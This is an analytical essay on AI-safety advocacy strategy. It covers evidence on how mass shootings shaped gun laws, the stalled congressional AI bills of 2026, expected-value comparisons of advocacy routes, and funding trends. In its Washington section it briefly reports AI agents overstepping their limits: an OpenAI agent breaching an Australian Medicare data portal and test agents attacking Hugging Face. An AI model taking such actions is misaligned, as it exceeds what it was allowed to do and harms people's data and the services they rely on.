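The best measurement of how events affect legislation comes from American gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2020) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. It defines a mass shooting as one incident, unrelated to gangs or other crime, in which someone killed at least four people, at least three of whom had no family or romantic tie to the killer. It compares states before and after a shooting with states that had none.

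This comparison works because the timing of mass shootings is close to random. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment helped predict where one would happen. Luca and colleagues also ran the analysis on invented shootings and, as expected, found no effect.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by 15 percent, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state, even though mass shootings accounted for only about 0.13 percent of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun murders. An extra hour of coverage on the main television networks' evening news was associated with 13 percent more bills, but deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so the separate effect of coverage is uncertain.

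Republican legislatures passed laws in the direction their party already favoured. The number of laws they passed that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change under Democratic legislatures in laws that loosened or tightened restrictions. They found a significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions only after shootings that killed ten or more people, and that result rests on only 11 cases.

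| Outcome in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48 percent | Up 11 percent, could be chance |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32 percent | Up 7 percent, could be chance |
| Laws loosening restrictions | Up 115 percent | No significant change |
| Laws tightening restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

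The study could have missed some tightening. The people who classified the laws worked from short summaries, and the two assigned to each law often disagreed, so only 37 percent of laws went into the analysis of direction. The method also can't detect a response across the whole country at once. Florida's Republican legislature did tighten some gun rules within a month of the 2018 Parkland school shooting, such as by raising the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it let some teachers carry guns in school.

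Luca and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the parties. Republicans had a reputation on gun issues that they wanted to use, and their voters were more likely to write letters and donate. Gun control organizations had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. When a shooting put guns on the agenda, the better-organized side was ready with proposals that made guns easier to carry.

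*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. Comparing those counties with counties where an attempted mass shooting failed gave a similar result. A loss that small and local would rarely change who controls a state legislature.

Gun control groups have since become better organized. Christopher Poliquin, who co-wrote the study, told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter laws would now be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue made news. Opponents have organized too, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

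For a small advocacy group, this means that preparation pays off only if the people in power are at least open to its proposal. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year of an event that opens a window on AI incidents. The chance of at least one in five years is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If the government is open to a reporting rule half the time, and a prepared group then wins three times in ten, the group's chance of success is 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10 percent. If a group that starts drafting after the event wins one time in 20, its chance is under 2 percent. These inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes only one attempt. But it shows why a group should consider who will be in office when the event happens and prepare for a hostile government too. The same incident could lead a legislature that fears falling behind China to pass a law the group would dislike.

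### Washington in the summer and autumn of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 gave Congress a reason to act, though it learned of some of them late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Neither incident killed anyone. Both were weak focusing events by Birkland's criteria, because the damage was limited and officials did not always learn of it when it happened. A reporting rule would reduce the delay, so a group that wins one also makes future incidents more likely to get attention.

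Then, in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). A resignation is an unusual focusing event because it harms nobody and reveals a danger only if people believe the person resigning. But a warning from inside a leading company is harder to dismiss as campaigning than one from an advocacy group.

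The Senate had been slow to react to the summer's incidents. Stan reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup scheduled before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety instead. Things moved faster in September.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches the Australian Medicare portal |
| July | Agents that OpenAI is testing attack Hugging Face |
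| September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 10 September | Senators from both parties are reportedly ready to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week |
| 14 September | President Trump dismisses calls for new AI guardrails |
| 16 September | Reporters describe the window before the midterms as nearly closed |
| 29 September | Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat, say their talks are at a standstill |
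| November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| Early December | Members of Congress have three strong AI safety bills or drafts ready |

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported the optimism of 10 September, which lasted about a day. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had already raised concerns on X, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described senators disagreeing over how far to go. The talks were still the most likely route to a law that year. Less than a week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut". The same day, the coalition of 20 organizations sent Senate leaders its letter, probably too late to affect the talks.

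### Which proposals were ready

Congress had plenty of AI proposals in mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several bipartisan ones, but says none seemed to have a critical mass of support.

| Authors | Main idea | State of the proposal in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Public safety plans from large developers; override of state laws for three years | Published |
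| John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models; override of state laws | No published text |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Tests of advanced AI by the Energy Department | Written, and its authors wanted a vote |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Compulsory kill switches; shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security | Written, but short of support |
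| John Kennedy (Republican), Senate | A kill switch that companies control | Ready for a request to pass it without a vote |
| Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate | A ban on superintelligence | Written, with no date for a vote |

The proposal from the most powerful senators was the least finished. Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Cruz, who ran the committee, could have scheduled a markup and a vote, but their staff were still negotiating how much power the government should have. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported a debate over whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that companies were taking reasonable precautions. The draft could build on a similar bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal had a text, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment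 on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes them pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, but they didn't control the schedule.

All the named authors were members of Congress. Small advocacy groups may have supplied some of the language, as they did in California, but Congress keeps no record of a bill's outside sponsors. The number of proposals suggests that specialists had not gone through the slow process Kingdon describes, in which they argue over competing ideas until most of them accept one. Three of the six proposals would each have put a different department in charge of testing models or shutting them down. A committee can decide which department should be in charge, but usually not in the seven weeks before an election.

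### What stopped them

One obstacle was the override of state laws. Cantwell opposed an override if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing. The Obernolte and Trahan draft had already met resistance for the same reason. But Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, so Democrats were not united against a deal.

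President Trump was another obstacle. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the next day that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. Several senators said that Republicans hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day. Challengers on the 98 Washington issues also rarely won when the administration opposed them.

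The Senate was also short of time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal that would get a vote in the time left and pointed to other priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills. Kennedy planned to avoid the problem by asking for unanimous consent, which takes almost no floor time but fails if a single senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that passing any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely in the lame-duck session between the election and January. Opponents also blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

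These obstacles made each other worse. Democrats would give up state laws only in exchange for strong federal rules, which the president opposed. Finding a compromise that satisfied both would have taken months, and the senators had weeks. By 29 September, Cruz was saying that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz's account emphasizes the disagreement between the parties. Presidential opposition was probably at least as important, because it gave Republican senators little reason to make the concessions Democrats wanted, but one case can't show how much each contributed.

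The executive branch moved faster than Congress. In mid-September Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning the heads of AI companies to the White House, and the companies later reached a voluntary accord with the administration. By early December the White House's SI Force had told the developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This was a striking step for a president who had called the issue a hoax. It fits the finding that events most affect the early and easy stages of policymaking, since an administration can act without 60 senators. But a later president can drop such a requirement, as Trump dropped Biden's executive order, and companies can leave a voluntary accord. The accord may also have made a law seem less urgent, although the bills introduced after the election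 were stronger than earlier ones.

### After the midterms

In the first week of December, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues call these two the strongest and most comprehensive federal AI proposals so far, and group them with a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill goes furthest by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

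None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, unlike Trahan's earlier draft with Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The incidents and Coxon's warning probably contributed, as did the election, which gave Democrats less reason to give up state laws for a deal with Republicans. The three bills also agree on where to put the regulator, which the September proposals did not. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were closer to ready in December than in September, when attention was rising.

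It is too early to say whether the events of 2026 will lead to a federal law. Trump can still veto a bill from the new Congress, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law would need either his signature or many Republican votes. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and 17 months after the Hugging Face attack would be December 2027. If Congress has passed nothing by then, the case will resemble the mass shootings, which led to many more bills but few of the laws that campaigners wanted. If it passes a law, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the election.

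Bills that don't pass by early January expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can change the text when they do. In Newsweek, AI governance specialist Nuala O'Connor says there appears to be support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports. A small group with a finished definition of "serious" could offer it to the sponsors of all three bills before they file new versions.

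## How to divide effort between the routes

A ten-person group that spends January offering its definition of "serious" to the sponsors of the three federal bills has less time for state legislators, coalition partners and reporters. To decide what to drop, it has to compare these routes on one scale. The usual scale is expected value per dollar:

value per dollar = (added chance × value per year × years in force − chance of harm × size of harm) ÷ cost

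The added chance is how much the group's work raises the probability that the policy passes. Years in force matter because a statute usually outlasts an executive order. A group can do harm by winning a rule that is worse than no rule, by winning a weak rule that blocks a better one, or by running a campaign that turns one party against the whole subject.

Lerner did a version of this calculation for lobbying Congress, using guessed ranges instead of single numbers. Lerner assumed that each campaign cost between $20,000 and $10 million, added up to five percentage points to a policy's chance, and gained between one and 100 million years of healthy life if the policy worked. Lerner also assumed that one policy in ten did harm. The median cost was $879 per year of healthy life, but the range covering 70 percent of results was $0 to $247,117. Most of that spread comes from the guess about how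 much good a policy would do, so choosing the right policy probably matters more than choosing the right tactic.

Stephen Clare of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, suggested in reply that issues may fall into two kinds, those that hardly move and those that a well-run campaign can win. If so, a group should first spend a little to find out which kind it has. Suppose a $1 million campaign adds 16 points on one issue in four and nothing on the others, an average of four points. If the group can identify the hopeless issues after spending $200,000, perhaps because no legislator will carry the bill, it can stop there three times out of four. The average cost then falls to $400,000 for the same average gain.

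### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an incident-reporting rule is worth 100 units for each year in force and would last eight years. A group has $1 million to spend on one route. Drafting for allies adds four points to the rule's chance, with a 5 percent chance of locking in a definition so weak that it does 100 units of harm:

0.04 × 100 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 27 units

The table repeats this calculation for five routes under three sets of conditions. Each cell gives the net value, followed by the added chance in percentage points and the chance of harm. All the inputs are guesses.

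| Route | Open government, little attention | Hostile government | Open government, high attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing undecided lawmakers | 7 (1 point, 1%) | 1 (0.25 points, 1%) | 7 (1 point, 1%) |
| Drafting for allies | 27 (4 points, 5%) | 3 (1 point, 5%) | 22 (4 points, 10%) |
| Building a varied coalition | 14 (2 points, 2%) | 6 (1 point, 2%) | 30 (4 points, 2%) |
| Mobilizing the public | 3 (1 point, 5%) | −1 (0.5 points, 5%) | 14 (3 points, 10%) |
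| Preparing for an event | 15 (2 points, 1%) | 11 (1.5 points, 1%) | 3 (0.5 points, 1%) |

Drafting comes first when the government is open and few people are watching. Under a hostile government, drafting and briefing lose three-quarters of their effect, just as the administration's opposition cut challengers' chances by three-quarters on the 98 Washington issues. Preparation then comes first, because the event it prepares for may happen after the government has changed. When attention rises, the varied coalition comes first, because such coalitions did best on Europe's most contested issues. Drafting in a hurry also becomes riskier, and it is too late to start preparing.

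A group that doubts an input can calculate how far off that input would have to be to change the decision. In the first column, for example, drafting ranks above preparation unless drafting's added chance falls below 2.5 points.

### How the routes compare

| Route | What it has changed | Evidence | Cost | Time | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading elites | Cosponsorships, signed statements, one cheap policy in Brazilian towns | Several field experiments with mixed results | Low: one to three staff | Weeks for a meeting, a year or more for a list of supporters | Lawmakers agree and do nothing |
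| Helping allies | Which bills exist and what they say | Bill records and case studies, no experiments | Low to moderate: a few specialists | One to two years per bill | A veto, or a law with weak definitions |
| Coalitions | Committee action, agency rules, the 2025 vote on state AI laws | Large datasets without random assignment, some in conflict | Moderate: mostly staff time | Months, ideally before the fight starts | Partners agree only on vague demands |
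| Public mobilization | State legislators' votes, local election results | Small experiments on letters and calls, rainfall studies of protests | Low in a few districts, very high for Congress | Weeks for calls, years for a network | The issue becomes one party's cause |
| Preparing for events | Probably which proposals officials pick up | Good on what events do, weak on what preparation adds | Low: keeping a draft current | Unknown | No event comes, or it comes under a hostile government |

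The routes partly depend on one another. A bill needs a legislator to carry it, a workable text and enough support to get through committee. If a group puts the chances of these at 80, 20 and 50 percent, the bill's overall chance is 8 percent. Raising the chance of finding a legislator by 20 points would lift it to 10 percent, while raising the chance of a workable text by 20 points would lift it to 16 percent. A group should therefore work on whichever step is weakest, even if another route has better evidence behind it.

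Routes can also interfere with one another. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes a "glass ceiling" for pure advocacy organizations in international institutions. CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because officials see it as a serious organization, and it could lose that reputation by holding a street protest. The essay proposes dividing the work as mature fields do, with some groups working inside institutions and others applying pressure from outside. A funder can pay for both, but a ten-person group probably has to choose one.

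The same essay warns funders against rejecting a group because another one already covers an institution. Its author often heard that an organization was "already covered" and found that this meant one talk in 2023. According to the essay, officials also take a problem more seriously when they hear about it from several independent people. That is plausible, but the essay's main evidence for the effect of repetition comes from doorstep conversations with voters, not meetings with officials.

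### Why a group learns so little from its wins

Heavily outspent challengers on the 98 Washington issues had an estimated 17 percent chance of success within two years. Suppose a group's work raises that to 22 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need this many campaigns in each arm of an experiment:

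(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 980

The comparison would need 980 campaigns with the group's help and 980 without it. A hundred groups running two campaigns a year would take almost ten years to run that many, and someone would have to choose at random which campaigns received help.

Ten campaigns give little evidence of whether a group has an effect. A group with no effect would still win three or more of them 23 percent of the time, and a group that raises the chance of winning each campaign by five percentage points would do so 38 percent of the time. A donor who first thought these two cases equally likely, and then saw at least three wins, should be only 62 percent confident that the group had an effect.

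Real records are even less informative, because groups pick campaigns they expect to win and then describe their own part in them. The CeSIA essay credits a single ControlAI staff member with triggering the Canadian hearings on superintelligence and adds, "It seems to work!" That conclusion is premature because the Canadian study of AI had other likely causes. The claim that ControlAI's British campaign was exceptionally cost-effective was also premature.

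### Measures that resist self-flattery

A group's influence on a bill's wording is the easiest kind to check. Before meeting anyone, the group can give an outsider a dated copy of its draft that includes a few arbitrary details, such as a 96-hour reporting deadline. If the bill later includes that deadline, the group almost certainly influenced the text. The group can claim very little if the bill only requires "timely" reports, which a dozen other organizations also requested. Even a match shows only that drafters used the text, and the clause might have little practical effect.

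To measure its effect on votes, the group needs someone outside it to predict, before its work begins, how each committee member will vote. It can then compare the predictions with the result. One unexpected vote could have many causes, but repeated surprises among the members the group worked on would be informative.

An evaluator can also interview aides and officials about how a decision came about, without saying which group is paying for the interview. If several of them mention the group unprompted, that is stronger evidence of its influence than a thank-you letter, though their memories will still favour well-known organizations.

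Choosing at random which offices to approach first is the closest a group can get to an experiment. One group would reach too few offices to detect a five-point change on a single bill, but ten groups that each randomized 200 offices and pooled their results would have about enough. A funder could make randomizing and pooling a condition of its grants.

The CeSIA essay favors judging the work by how many people's minds it changes. It cites a count of 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. Such a count is useful for following the whole field, but it can't show which group caused the change, or whether new AI models and incidents did.

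### The case for moving money to advocacy

The best-known argument about dividing effort in AI governance is *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025. Jason Green-Lowe wrote it under the name Mass_Driver while running the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that was short of money, and one post was partly an appeal for donations. Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate, and thinks the ratio should be reversed.

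If governance research changes policy only by making advocates more effective, a researcher has to make all 56 advocates almost 2 percent more effective to be worth as much as one extra advocate. If all 200 researchers did that, advocates would be more than four times as effective as they would be without research, which seems unlikely. But researchers also influence policy directly. Officials and companies read their work, and California's governor asked academics, not campaigners, what should replace SB 1047.

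Green-Lowe (2025) argued in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that waiting would not help. Companies gain most of the profit from an early release and bear little of the damage, so they need an outside reason to get a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator. CAIP's proposed law would have cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. Green-Lowe compared this with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, worth $1 trillion at $1 million per life.

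That $1 trillion is the value of the law, and a campaign's share depends on how much it raises the law's chance of passing. Raising that chance by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion, but lowering it by a point would do $10 billion of damage, so high stakes are a reason to act only if advocacy usually helps. Green-Lowe thinks it does, and that anyone who can hold a polite conversation is unlikely to do net damage.

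Green-Lowe wanted funders to double or triple advocacy budgets, commit money for several years and pay recruiters, partly because advocacy takes time. Green-Lowe estimated that a bill with massive support in May 2025 could produce working rules by October 2027, but that having to build the support first would delay them until about 2030. Advocates also improve mainly by practising. CAIP took all of 2024 to hire ten people because its budget was so limited and uncertain that it hired only one or two at a time. Green-Lowe also thinks experienced lobbyists avoid new organizations that can't guarantee funding.

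The CeSIA essay reaches a similar conclusion from Europe, arguing that governments and companies have yet to use what researchers already know. The best-rated AI company scored 35 percent in an assessment by SaferAI, a French non-profit, while a company that copied every good practice already in use somewhere would score 59 percent. US law still did not require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although specialists had recommended it for years. The essay recommends between one and three advocates for every researcher. Its author admits to having "skin in this game" because CeSIA does this kind of work.

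### The case for more research, or for caution

Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2021 that experts did not agree on which policies would help, or even on whether faster AI progress was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, still prefers light regulation because governments that act early may lock in bad rules. The CeSIA essay traces this disagreement to how likely each side thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance near 50% will accept a flawed law that Ball would reject.

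Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that raising alarm without a concrete proposal can make things worse, for instance by inspiring people to start new AI companies. Some campaigners now make specific requests, such as enforcing the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but this doesn't answer his concern about groups that make none.

Critics also worried, as Anton Leicht did about SB 1047, that a failed bill would show other governments that the case for regulation was weak. Green-Lowe replied that any serious bill draws opposition, and that four technology companies already had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 who would notice such a bill. Events in California mostly support Green-Lowe, because SB 1047 was vetoed but led to the expert report and then to SB 53, though one case can't show that failure is usually harmless.

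Even people who favour advocacy disagree about the risk of polarization. In the comments on Green-Lowe's post, one reader argued that safety advocates had turned Republicans against AI rules by taking technical proposals to the Biden administration. Green-Lowe partly agreed, calling it careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. Green-Lowe advises groups to back bills with sponsors from both parties, hire staff from both, and give advocates about four hours of training in neutral language. Another reader defended Biden's order, saying it had made safety testing a normal subject for government.

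The newest reply, *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), rejects this worry and argues that once a cause is popular and prominent, a partisan who takes it up looks better and the cause looks no worse. Its evidence includes President Trump's retreat on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism. Tariffs are a weak comparison because the president could change them alone, whereas a new AI law usually needs Republican votes in the Senate. Prominence also did not help gun control in Republican legislatures, which loosened gun laws after mass shootings. A group whose work depends on meetings with both parties should probably let partisans campaign on AI without joining them.

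Research and advocacy overlap more than either side of this debate assumes. Field experiments found that legislators responded to a neutral briefer and not to an advocate, although the difference could have been due to chance. If neutral sources do persuade better, turning most researchers into campaigners would weaken some of the credibility that advocates get from citing them. The research most worth funding produces a usable text or a clear demonstration. For example, CeSIA's head shows policymakers the same experiment on misbehaving AI models in every presentation. GovAI, the British research centre whose staff wrote the history of the Bletchley summit, seems to be moving in the same direction and plans a larger presence in Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

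### What the large funders pay for

Funders expect to give much more in 2026 than in 2025. The figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of them as best guesses and counts some money twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, training, and a new US policy team |
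| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Includes US policy advocacy |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its funder, Jaan Tallinn, favours liability laws, speed limits and off-switches |

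Research gets the biggest grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. According to the same post, the foundation spent $168 million on technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's position on policy work is changing. In June 2026 it hired a specialist to fund strategic communications on AI governance, and in July it hired Caleb Watney from a Washington think tank to run public policy. According to its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, each new grantmaker should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and one aim is to build bipartisan coalitions that survive a change of government. Longview calls US policy advocacy an underfunded priority in *Join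 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

Tax law makes lobbying harder to fund than research. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) explains that American charities can do only limited lobbying, while social welfare organizations (501(c)(4)s) can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Most private foundations give these organizations little. The post calculates that a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity spends $658,750 after the tax deduction, so giving $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost the donor the same. It also reports that the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. A commenter objected that the post had missed several large policy grants by Coefficient Giving, and the author replied that those had gone to charities.

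Political donors have not held back in the same way. Safety groups and donors spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, by Curi's count, which is about 150 times that lobbying budget. This spending also hurts their reputation. Public First Action, a group on the safety side, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, so a lawmaker who dislikes a safety bill can now say that secret money is behind it.

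Much of this money depends on the companies that safety groups want to regulate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year that depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years, and one person consulted thought the chance was above 10 percent. Groups should therefore ask for multi-year grants while funders are rich, and avoid hiring so fast that a crash would force them to close.

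### A split for 2027

For a ten-person group seeking a new federal law, conditions are close to those in the hostile column, because Trump can still veto it. Several state governments are more open. A reasonable division would have four people drafting bills for allies, mostly in two or three states where the governor might sign them. Two could recruit coalition partners, starting with Republican attorneys general, and two could brief lawmakers to find an author for the next bill. One could keep the federal bill text ready in case of an incident, and the last could raise money and run the measurements. The group would leave mass mobilization to partners that have members.

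The administration may still want technical help, even if it opposes a statute. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the White House's SI Force assigned one official, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report AI incidents. Advocacy groups could send his office a definition of a "serious" incident now. A later president could discard the scheme, so it probably won't last long, but offering a finished text takes almost no effort.

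A funder can pay different groups to follow different routes, so it doesn't have to guess which one will work. It could keep perhaps a fifth of its policy budget unspent for sudden openings. The Senate's opening in September 2026 lasted less than three weeks. Large funders can move that fast, as Coefficient Giving did recently when it approved a $10 million research grant 12 days after the first conversation.
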